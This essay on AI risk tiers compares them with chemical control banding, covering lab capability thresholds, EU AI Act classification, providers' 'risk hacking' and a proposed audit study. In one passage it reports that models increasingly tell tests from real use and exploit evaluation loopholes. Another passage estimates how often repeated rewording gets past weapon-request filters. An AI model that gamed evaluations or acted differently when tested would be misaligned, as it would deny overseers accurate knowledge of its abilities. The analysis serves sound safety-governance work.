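The developers of the most advanced models tier by capability rather than by adding up points. In their safety frameworks, they name a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commit to particular safeguards when a model has it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

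Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in September 2023 without defining the highest ones. Like the biosafety levels that inspired them, they require the precautions for a level to be in place before work at that level goes ahead. Biologists mostly know what a microbe has done to people or animals before they assign it a level, but Anthropic has to classify a model that hardly anyone has used. The model's abilities can also grow after release when someone connects it to better tools.

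In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level before determining whether the model needed it. The threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not clearly do so for Opus 4. It therefore strengthened protections against theft of the model and its misuse for such weapons, and continued its evaluation. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

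The decision resembles HSE's advice to enter the larger batch size when a user can't decide between two. It is also a sensible way to treat a model near the edge of a band when further testing is slow and one error is so much worse than the other. If the model was below the threshold, the company paid for security it did not need and its filters may have blocked some legitimate researchers, but if it was above, weaker safeguards could have contributed to a catastrophe.

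Other developers use similar tiers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", which trigger protection against theft of the model and a review of safeguards before deployment. In all three frameworks, the company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold.

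### Biology tests in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. Its September 2026 system card treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In "Fable and Mythos 5.2", published that month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

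Threshold tests work best when abilities grow gradually, because a company can then see a model approaching the threshold and prepare the next set of safeguards. A sudden jump removes that warning. The tests can also miss an ability a model already has. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Test results also reflect only the abilities that testers were able to draw out, so they set a lower bound on what a more skilled or patient user could achieve.

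Hygienists have an easier version of this problem because a solvent behaves the same whether or not someone is sampling the air, and they can check a forecast they doubt by measuring the air in the workshop. Nobody can safely test directly whether a model would help a terrorist succeed, so companies rely on substitutes such as question sets and supervised exercises.

### Defining a tier by the harm it allows

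A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, not on how much harm to expect from it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds for training computation, capability and risk. Training computation is easy to measure early but is a very imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use a threshold like the EU's 10^25 operations only as a first filter. Capability is a better proxy. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood of a given harm, for example by requiring that a model not raise the chance of a certain cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points.

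Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the steps by which a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and identifies the capability level at which the risk would become too great and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

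Suppose a company will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance that a particular attack succeeds. It estimates that 20 groups attempt the attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, for a total of about 0.2%. The total can rise to 0.3%, so the model can raise each group's chance by at most half. With 100 such groups, the total starts at about 1% and can rise only to 1.1%, so the model can raise each group's chance by at most a tenth. The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of groups, which the company can hardly know.

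The main objection to risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, which Koessler and colleagues accept. They add that a company may be tempted to produce low estimates, that general-purpose models have too many uses to model easily, and that someone has to weigh benefits against deaths. But a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting a risk after the results come in. It also lets the company replace safeguards as better ones appear. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

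Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a paper that grew out of a meeting of experts at the University of Oxford, go further and would define the tiers themselves by expected harm. In their illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious harm are not. If a single level of expected harm separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, the serious harm must be between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one (0.85 / 0.05 and 0.95 / 0.01). A table that covered both petty fraud and a pandemic would need many more columns, and without them it would have the faults Cox found in risk matrices.

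Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the best place to start, because attacks already have a reporting system and minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones, giving modellers data to check their estimates against. Where harm can't be quantified, as with damage to fundamental rights, they would define tiers by how much of a described scenario has come true. They would use capability tiers only as a last resort, whereas Koessler and colleagues make them the main tool for now.

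### Safety buffers and who chooses the safeguards

Caputo and colleagues want safety buffers that keep a system out of a lower tier unless it is clearly below the threshold. They would make the buffers wider where measurement is poorer and where the tier is higher. Canada's deduction has the opposite effect at the top of the scale, since it moves more systems down from Level IV than from any other level.

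Less accurate estimates need a larger buffer, which puts more cases in too strict a band. In the earlier model of tenfold bands, doubling every estimate cut under-classification to about 2.5% when the typical error was a factor of two. If the typical error is a factor of ten, reaching the same rate requires multiplying every estimate by about 35, which puts about 84% of cases in too strict a band. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk could easily be off by more than a factor of ten, so a buffer large enough to be safe might leave the lower tiers almost empty.

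Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach safeguards to tiers. Under a risk budget, a company may choose any combination that brings the expected harm down to an acceptable level. For example, it could weigh a $500,000 filter that reduces misuse by 10% against the alternatives. This encourages cheaper and better safeguards, but it only works if someone can measure how much each one helps. Alternatively, a regulator can require particular safeguards in each tier whatever they cost, as HSE's table does with ventilation and enclosures. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is young or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

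Safeguards do little to reduce a model's risk if attackers can remove them. Caputo and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable model may then belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer adds, in which case nobody should deploy it. They also want companies to classify each model repeatedly, from before training until after release, because a new way to bypass its filters can raise its risk even if the model hasn't changed.

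Companies currently set most of these thresholds themselves. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the acceptable level of risk, and Caputo and colleagues want public deliberation and governments to settle it, because competition gives companies a reason to cut corners on the riskiest models.

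## What AI tiers could take from control banding, and where the comparison fails

Searches of the web and research preprints in late 2026 found no published work that applies control banding to AI risk tiers. The six lessons below and the study that follows them are therefore mostly inferences from separate evidence on control banding and on AI tiers, and nobody has tried them out.

Hygienists have carried the method into new fields before. In Safety+Health's *A look at control banding*, David Zalk, co-author of the 2008 history of the method, recalls thinking in 2007 that the same mindset must have uses beyond bulk chemicals. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for scoring AI risk, also has "banding" tables. Its governance multiplier is 1.0 for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, 0.75 for limited-risk systems and 0.6 for minimal-risk systems. These multipliers adjust a score, whereas a control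 band specifies which protection to install.

### Algorithmic hygiene

The closest published idea is Sadowski's (2025) "algorithmic hygiene", from *You vs. the Robot Factory*, an article in the American hygienists' magazine. Sadowski imagines a chemical factory where algorithms run the reactions, ventilation and driverless vehicles, and send workers orders by phone. Sadowski thinks a hygienist inspecting it can extend existing methods, as researchers did with nanomaterials once they accepted that these were chemicals too.

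Sadowski proposes five principles. Hygienists should speak of "trained algorithms" instead of AI, because the phrase describes a process. They should separate the algorithm from the machine that carries it, since a self-driving forklift may follow fixed rules instead. Software has no physical substance, so it can't create a new chemical or mechanical hazard, but it can change the risk from existing ones and cause stress directly by changing how people work. Ordinary "hazard-side" methods of assessing exposure still work, and "system-side" questions about the algorithm improve on them. Finally, the employer can apply some controls, but only the software's developer can apply others.

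The principle about hazard-side methods is the most useful one for AI tiers. A hygienist can measure the air in a building with algorithm-controlled ventilation without knowing how the algorithm works. System-side questions might then help explain a bad reading. For example, developers may have trained the algorithm in dry California, while the building is in humid Florida. A regulator could check a hiring tool in the same order, looking first at which applicants employers wrongly rejected and then at the model.

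Algorithmic hygiene has no bands or tiers, and Sadowski based it on an informal literature review and conversations with hygienists. It also covers only harm to workers. A rejected job applicant never joins the workplace, so nobody there would notice the harm unless the employer kept records.

### Judge hazard and exposure separately

The EU AI Act's high-risk tier has no equivalent of HSE's exposure scale, so a bakery using a CV-ranking tool has the same duties as a supermarket chain using one. Adding a scale for how many people a system affects would concentrate effort where a fault would hurt more people.

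*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) already proposes something similar to control banding, sorting biological AI systems into tiers by how useful they are for misuse, how easily people can access them, and how bad the consequences could be. Access takes the place of exposure, since a model that anyone can download reaches more potential attackers than one on a locked server. The scheme also identifies where a safeguard can best stop each kind of misuse and who should act there, such as the developer, a synthesis company or a laboratory. The tiers are a heuristic for coordinating governance, and nobody has validated them as a score.

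The table below sketches a possible two-scale scheme for systems that make decisions about people, with cut-offs invented for illustration. The cells follow HSE's addition rule, so one step on either scale changes the duties by one level.

| Worst likely harm to one person | Under 1,000 decisions a year | 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience, easy to reverse | No special duties | Documentation | Full high-risk duties |
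| Loss of a job, loan or school place | Documentation | Full high-risk duties | Full duties and an outside audit |
| Death or imprisonment | Full high-risk duties | Full duties and an outside audit | Full duties and an outside audit |

Providers rarely know how widely their customers use a system, so employers would have to count the decisions and report back. A company near a cut-off could also split its product in two to stay under it.

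A lawyer would object that an applicant rejected by the bakery has suffered the same wrong as one rejected by the supermarket. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the Act as "severity-first", meaning that the legislators judged how serious each interference with rights was and considered probability only afterwards. The Act bans some practices however rarely they would do harm.

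But a scheme with two scales can respect that. HSE ignores the amount used when a substance is in group E, and lawmakers could likewise exclude the gravest harms from the reach scale. For other harms, reach is a better guide to how closely to check a system than to whether its provider has any duties. For example, it makes sense to require an outside audit of every supermarket tool and a shorter file for the bakery's.

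### State what each tier should achieve

The hygienists who tested HSE's tool could find fault with it because its target concentrations gave them something to measure against.

AI law rarely offers such a number. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The preamble to the European Union's Digital Omnibus states that adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images in each case, but it doesn't specify how much reduction is sufficient.

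Other industries set more exact thresholds. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must show that the risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. They found that AI developers mostly watch for a loosely defined condition that may or may not lead to a loosely defined action.

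A hiring filter could have a target of wrongly rejecting at most 2% of the qualified applicants in any group. Checking this would take fairly little work. If the true rate were 2%, a review of 150 qualified applicants would find at least one wrong rejection about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), so finding none among 150 qualified applicants from each group would be decent evidence that the filter meets the target. Most of the work would be judging who was qualified without relying on the filter.

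Targets could also define the tiers themselves. Koessler and colleagues describe how two risk thresholds create three tiers. Risk in the top tier is unacceptable, and risk in the middle tier is acceptable only with specified safety measures. The European Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and those further guidelines would be a natural place for numerical targets.

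Lawmakers have reasons to avoid numerical limits. If they set a limit of 2%, they publicly declare it tolerable to wrongly reject one qualified applicant in 50. Companies may also focus on meeting the limit and neglect anything it doesn't cover. For the rarest harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, nobody could measure whether a company had met the limit.

British nuclear regulators rely less on fixed numbers. Operators must reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit, and the regulator judges each plant separately. That approach suits a few dozen reactors and a regulator with many engineers. It would be much harder to apply to thousands of software products, where a rough number is probably better than a word like "appropriate".

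### Choose the default for untested systems on purpose

Each banding scheme has a rule for missing data, and that rule determines who bears the consequences of the gap. Like HSE's web tool, the Act's list and Canada's questionnaire both default to a low classification.

Missing facts are normal for AI systems. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a system's public documents, works out the facts relevant to the Act and derives a risk level. The tool was tried on two open-source systems, one that ranks CVs and one that outlines organs in medical scans. Of the 44 facts on its list, 38 remained unknown for the first system and 39 for the second. Either system could have many more risky features than its documents show.

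A strict default should work better for AI than for chemicals. A workshop owner can't run the toxicity test that might lower a strict band, but an AI provider can test its own system. Since the provider also has to meet the tier's requirements, it would gain from any test that lowered the tier. Anthropic was in this position when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards and continued testing.

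Treating unlisted AI systems as high-risk by default would burden harmless products, just as a strict rule for blanks burdens sugar and starch. If one unlisted system in 20 were dangerous, 19 harmless products would go through the checks for every one that needed them. A high default is also legally difficult, because a company has to know its duties before it sells anything, and "high-risk until you prove otherwise" would cover spam filters and video games.

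NIOSH's practice of withholding a band suggests a compromise. A use outside the list would get no tier at first, but once a system made decisions about, say, 100,000 people a year, its provider would have to register it and answer a short set of questions. Authorities would then at least know which unlisted systems affect many people.

### Send unclear cases to an expert

HSE's tool refers anyone who uses it for a carcinogen to a specialist, whether or not they feel uncertain.

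Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) report in *Self-Service or Not?* that users who have to ask for help themselves seldom do. They built a web questionnaire for classifying systems under the EU AI Act, based on articles 5, 6 and 50, and had 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff use it on AI systems. They watched the first 11 at work and logged the clicks of the other 67. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether other EU laws required an outside assessment of the product, which takes detailed knowledge of 20 pieces of legislation. Only about 9% of the 67 opened an expert's contact details, although the availability of an expert got the highest rating in the final survey.

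Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure how often the answers were right. But several of the 11 people they watched checked a system against the prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse it, although the questions were about its intended use. This often led to a wrong classification, and those people might not have thought they needed an expert.

An automatic rule would refer the case whenever a user answered "not sure" to a question that decides the tier. The appliedAI Institute couldn't classify 40% of the company systems it studied, so such a rule could produce a lot of referrals, as HSE's tool did in Japan. AI has an advantage over workplace control banding because one ruling can cover many products, whereas each workshop needs its own visit. For example, if an authority published a decision on tools that flag applicants without a lorry licence, every other maker of such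 a tool could rely on it.

Experts may not agree either. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues asked five researchers in AI ethics to classify their two systems. All five put the CV-ranking tool in the high-risk tier. For the medical tool, which also predicts body statistics from scans, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one couldn't tell. The team had picked this system because the deciding fact was contestable, so the split shows that experts can disagree on hard cases but not how often such cases occur. Lawyers might also have been more consistent than these ethicists. Still, a referral scheme should send hard cases to at least two people and publish their reasons.

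### Add a second review near cut-offs

HSE's tool and Canada's questionnaire both have cut-offs where a tiny difference in the input changes the result. Designers can add a safety margin by making the cut-off stricter, or require a second review of any case close to it.

The review is usually the better choice, because a margin only creates a new edge, and a case just outside it still avoids all the extra duties. With a review, crossing the edge of the zone changes, at most, whether someone else checks the file. If the Canadian government required an independent check of every score within five points of a level boundary, the three review zones would cover 30 of the 169 points. About 18% of systems would need the check if scores were spread evenly.

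Departments would learn where the zone started and could aim for scores just below it, though they would have to shift their answers by more than one point. A wider zone makes this harder but takes more of the reviewers' time.

The Act's list of high-risk uses has no scores from which to draw such a zone. A practical substitute is to treat a case as near an edge if two assessors working separately choose different tiers. A claim for exemption under Article 6(3) is another sign of a borderline case, since the provider has conceded that the use is on the list.

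### Count errors in both directions

NIOSH reported only how often its bands were too mild, whereas Brooke's check of HSE's groups also counted those that were too strict.

AI researchers are used to reporting both kinds of error. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) describes scenarios whose tiers are known and tests how well an AI system can sort them. For the high-risk tier, precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.88, so for every 100 scenarios that belonged in the tier, the system found 88, missed 12, and wrongly added about 19 others. Results for limited and minimal risk were less clear-cut, because the Act doesn't define the border between them well.

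If a regulator thinks that a miss does five times as much damage as a false alarm, the 12 misses weigh 60 and the 19 false alarms weigh 19, so the sorter should put more systems in the strict tier. The regulator needs both counts to make this judgment.

Over-classification is hard to find because a firm that abandons a harmless product over the paperwork rarely complains. Under-classification is hard to find too, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows why waiting for complaints isn't enough. The city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. They also noted that the department had received only two complaints in two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit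 called enforcement "ineffective". These were breaches of duties rather than wrong tiers, but both problems need an independent second review of the cases.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The lessons so far are procedural, and most of them would apply in a field without numbers, but HSE's table would not. It works because hazard and exposure are measured in the same unit, milligrams per cubic metre of air or parts per million, and because each control cuts exposure by a roughly known factor. AI governance has neither a shared unit for hazard and exposure nor controls whose effects are known in this way.

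Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit, but a price means little for freedom of expression or the rule of law. When the Commission proposed the Act, it said it couldn't express the effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts do sometimes use money, though. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded a person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred their data abroad.

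Harms can be ranked without a unit of measurement. Gasiola and colleagues argue that courts rank rights whenever they let one outweigh another, and that the list of high-risk uses is itself a ranking by legislators. This is a fair reply to the claim that rights can't enter a risk scheme at all. But ranks can't be meaningfully added. If three harms are ranked from least to most severe, the third might be three times as bad as the first or a thousand times as bad, and an addition rule like HSE's only works if we know which. The illustrative table of duties above has this fault, because it assumes that one step in severity is worth one step in reach, which no measurement could show.

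Courts also rank rights within each case. The same emotion-recognition software is illegal for monitoring staff but allowed for safety reasons, so its rank depends on its purpose. A fixed table would lose much of this context. Chemists have some of the same problem, since the French and British schemes rank lethal poisons and carcinogens differently, but they can at least agree on what a lethal dose is.

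Safeguards are just as difficult to rate on a scale. Suppose two filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests when tested alone. Together they let through 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they fail on the same requests, in which case the second filter adds nothing. Human oversight is even less predictable, because the same recruiter may review rejections carefully one day and approve them in bulk another. HSE's tenfold factors were rough too, but hygienists could test them in workshops.

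### Systems that change, and people who attack them

A chemical's properties, such as toluene's boiling point, stay fixed, but an AI system can change after it has been classified. It may get a new model, new data or access to new tools, and people find uses that its makers hadn't thought of. Michael Hsu, acting head of the American national bank regulator until February 2025, discusses the danger of outdated categories in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors sorted deposits into types such as retail and wholesale, or operational and non-operational. When confidence vanished, what mattered was whether deposits were insured, which those categories didn't capture.

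Hsu thinks AI is especially prone to such mistakes. A bank can treat a chatbot as a model, as software or as a service from a supplier. Each category has its own rules, and none covers everything the chatbot does. Hsu recommends watching outcomes and revisiting the categories often. For AI tiers, this implies giving each classification an expiry date and reassessing it whenever a provider changes the model or connects it to new tools. Chemical bands need reassessment much less often, mainly when new toxicity data appear.

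The comparison with control banding is weakest when a model faces attackers. Solvent vapour doesn't adapt to controls, so a hygienist can use readings from ordinary days to estimate future exposure. A person trying to get weapon instructions from a model will keep rewording the request until something works. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An average success rate measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. Biosecurity is a better guide here because people in that field plan for theft and sabotage.

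### Reasons to classify low

COSHH Essentials gives advice. An owner who understates the batch size gets a recommendation for cheaper controls but still has the same legal duty to protect workers. An AI provider placed in a lower tier, by contrast, avoids the higher tier's legal duties.

Gasiola and colleagues call the result "risk hacking". The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable and how severe a harm is, without a method for calculating either, so a provider can choose whichever method favours it. They give the example of a provider that estimates a probability purely from observed cases and then collects little data. Suppose a hiring tool wrongs one applicant in 1,000 and its maker reviews 200 decisions. The chance that the review finds nothing wrong is 82%. The maker could then report any of these figures:

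| Way of estimating | Probability of harm per decision |
|---|---|
| Share of reviewed decisions that did harm | 0 |
| Bayesian estimate, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.5% |
| Upper limit of a 95% confidence bound | 1.5% |

All three statistics are defensible and come from the same 200 decisions, yet the first puts the risk at zero. The choice of event matters as much. If the chance of wronging someone is one in 1,000 per decision, a system making 10,000 decisions a year will wrong about ten people, and it is practically certain to wrong at least one. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations. That would make selective reporting harder, but a provider could still collect too little data, so regulators should also require a minimum sample.

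The European Union's Omnibus explicitly leaves one such choice to the provider, who determines whether a component has a safety function. However, describing the component modestly doesn't help if its failure would endanger people.

Chemical suppliers also have a motive to classify low, since a harsher label can lose them customers. They differ from AI providers in degree, but the difference affects how errors accumulate. Hsu's other example is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks, investors and regulators all treated very different securities as equally safe because they were rated AAA. The category was convenient for everyone, and the mistake stayed hidden until it was too late. A low AI tier would be convenient for both provider and customer, so neither would have much reason to report that it is wrong.

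### A study of the Act's tiers

Nobody has measured how often providers put systems in the wrong tier under the final Act. In a study modeled on Jones and Nicas, an independent team could reclassify a random sample of systems, then check what safeguards each one has and what harm it does.

The sample could come from the EU database. Providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must still register their systems there, so it lists the cases where under-classification is most likely. Assessors would need the technical documents, which authorities can request but the public can't, so a national authority or the AI Office would have to run or sponsor the study. Three assessors would classify each system separately, without seeing the provider's classification.

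To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the sample size is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If 20% of the exemption claims are wrong, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points requires a sample of *n* = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 systems.

| Suspected error rate | Margin | Systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 62 |
| 20% | 5 points | 246 |
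| 20% | 3 points | 683 |
| 50% | 5 points | 385 |

If each assessor spent two hours on a system, 246 systems would take about 1,480 hours, or roughly nine months of one person's work. Separate estimates for all eight areas of the high-risk list would need about eight times as many systems. But if only 500 systems had claimed the exemption, about 165 would be enough, because the sample would be a large share of the total.

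The result would be the error rate among exemption claims, not the share of high-risk systems missing from that tier. Suppose the register lists 400 systems as high-risk, all correctly, and 600 as exempt, 20% of them wrongly. Then 120 of the 520 systems that belong in the high-risk tier, or 23%, are missing from it. The register also omits systems whose providers decided they weren't on the list. To find those, the team would need a second sample from sources such as public procurement records and software catalogues.

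In the second part, the assessors would record which required safeguards each system has and whether it meets a stated outcome, such as the 2% limit on wrongly rejected applicants.

| Safeguards for the high-risk tier | System meets the outcome | System misses the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In place | Consistent with the tier | Under-control error |
| Absent | Over-control error, if the tier requires them | What the tier predicts |

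For degreasing, Jones and Nicas's headline figure combined plants that had the recommended equipment with plants that had something weaker. The AI study should therefore record each safeguard separately, along with whether it worked, instead of a single yes or no for all of them.

Under the Act's transition rules, CV-ranking tools already on sale when the high-risk rules start can stay exempt, while later ones must comply. Comparing the two groups would show whether the rules change how the tools treat applicants. The newer tools would probably use better models, though, so the team would have to match older and newer tools carefully.

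### What to check the tiers against

A toxicity test can at least show that a chemical's hazard label is wrong. An AI system's legal category has to be checked against some other reference, and each candidate has a weakness.

The first is the set of worked examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines, which includes systems that should be classified as high-risk and systems that should not. These examples are the closest thing to official answers, but the guidelines aren't binding and the examples don't cover every use. They would be most useful for training assessors, who could classify a set of them before starting on real systems. The team would then know how often each assessor disagreed with the Commission.

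The assessors' majority view is the obvious reference for everything else. Its errors would bias the result in a predictable direction. If assessors were wrong about 10% of systems, whatever the true tier, they would measure a real error rate of 20% as 26%, because they would wrongly overturn 8% of cases and miss errors in 2%. The team could correct for this if it knew the assessors' error rate, but would then need about 462 systems to keep the 5-point margin.

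Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It can be low even when assessors rarely differ, because chance alone produces a lot of agreement when nearly all answers are the same. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had experts check whether their tool had drawn the right facts from the documents, and 62 of 72 answers were yes, yet alpha was −0.03. A study in which most systems were plainly high-risk would face the same problem, so it should report the raw agreement as well.

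Decisions by authorities and courts would carry more weight than either, but they will come slowly, and they can't serve as a random sample because they will mostly concern disputed cases. An AI classifier could first sort thousands of systems, so that assessors could take more of their sample from the doubtful ones, provided they weighted the results to correct for the oversampling.

All these references test whether people apply the Act's categories correctly, but not whether the categories are in the right place. Brooke checked the placement of the hazard groups by comparing them with health-based limits. To check the Act's categories, the team would have to look for harm in every tier, including among systems that everybody agrees are minimal risk. If the unlisted systems harmed as many people per decision as the high-risk ones, the list would be wrong, even if every provider had interpreted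 it correctly.
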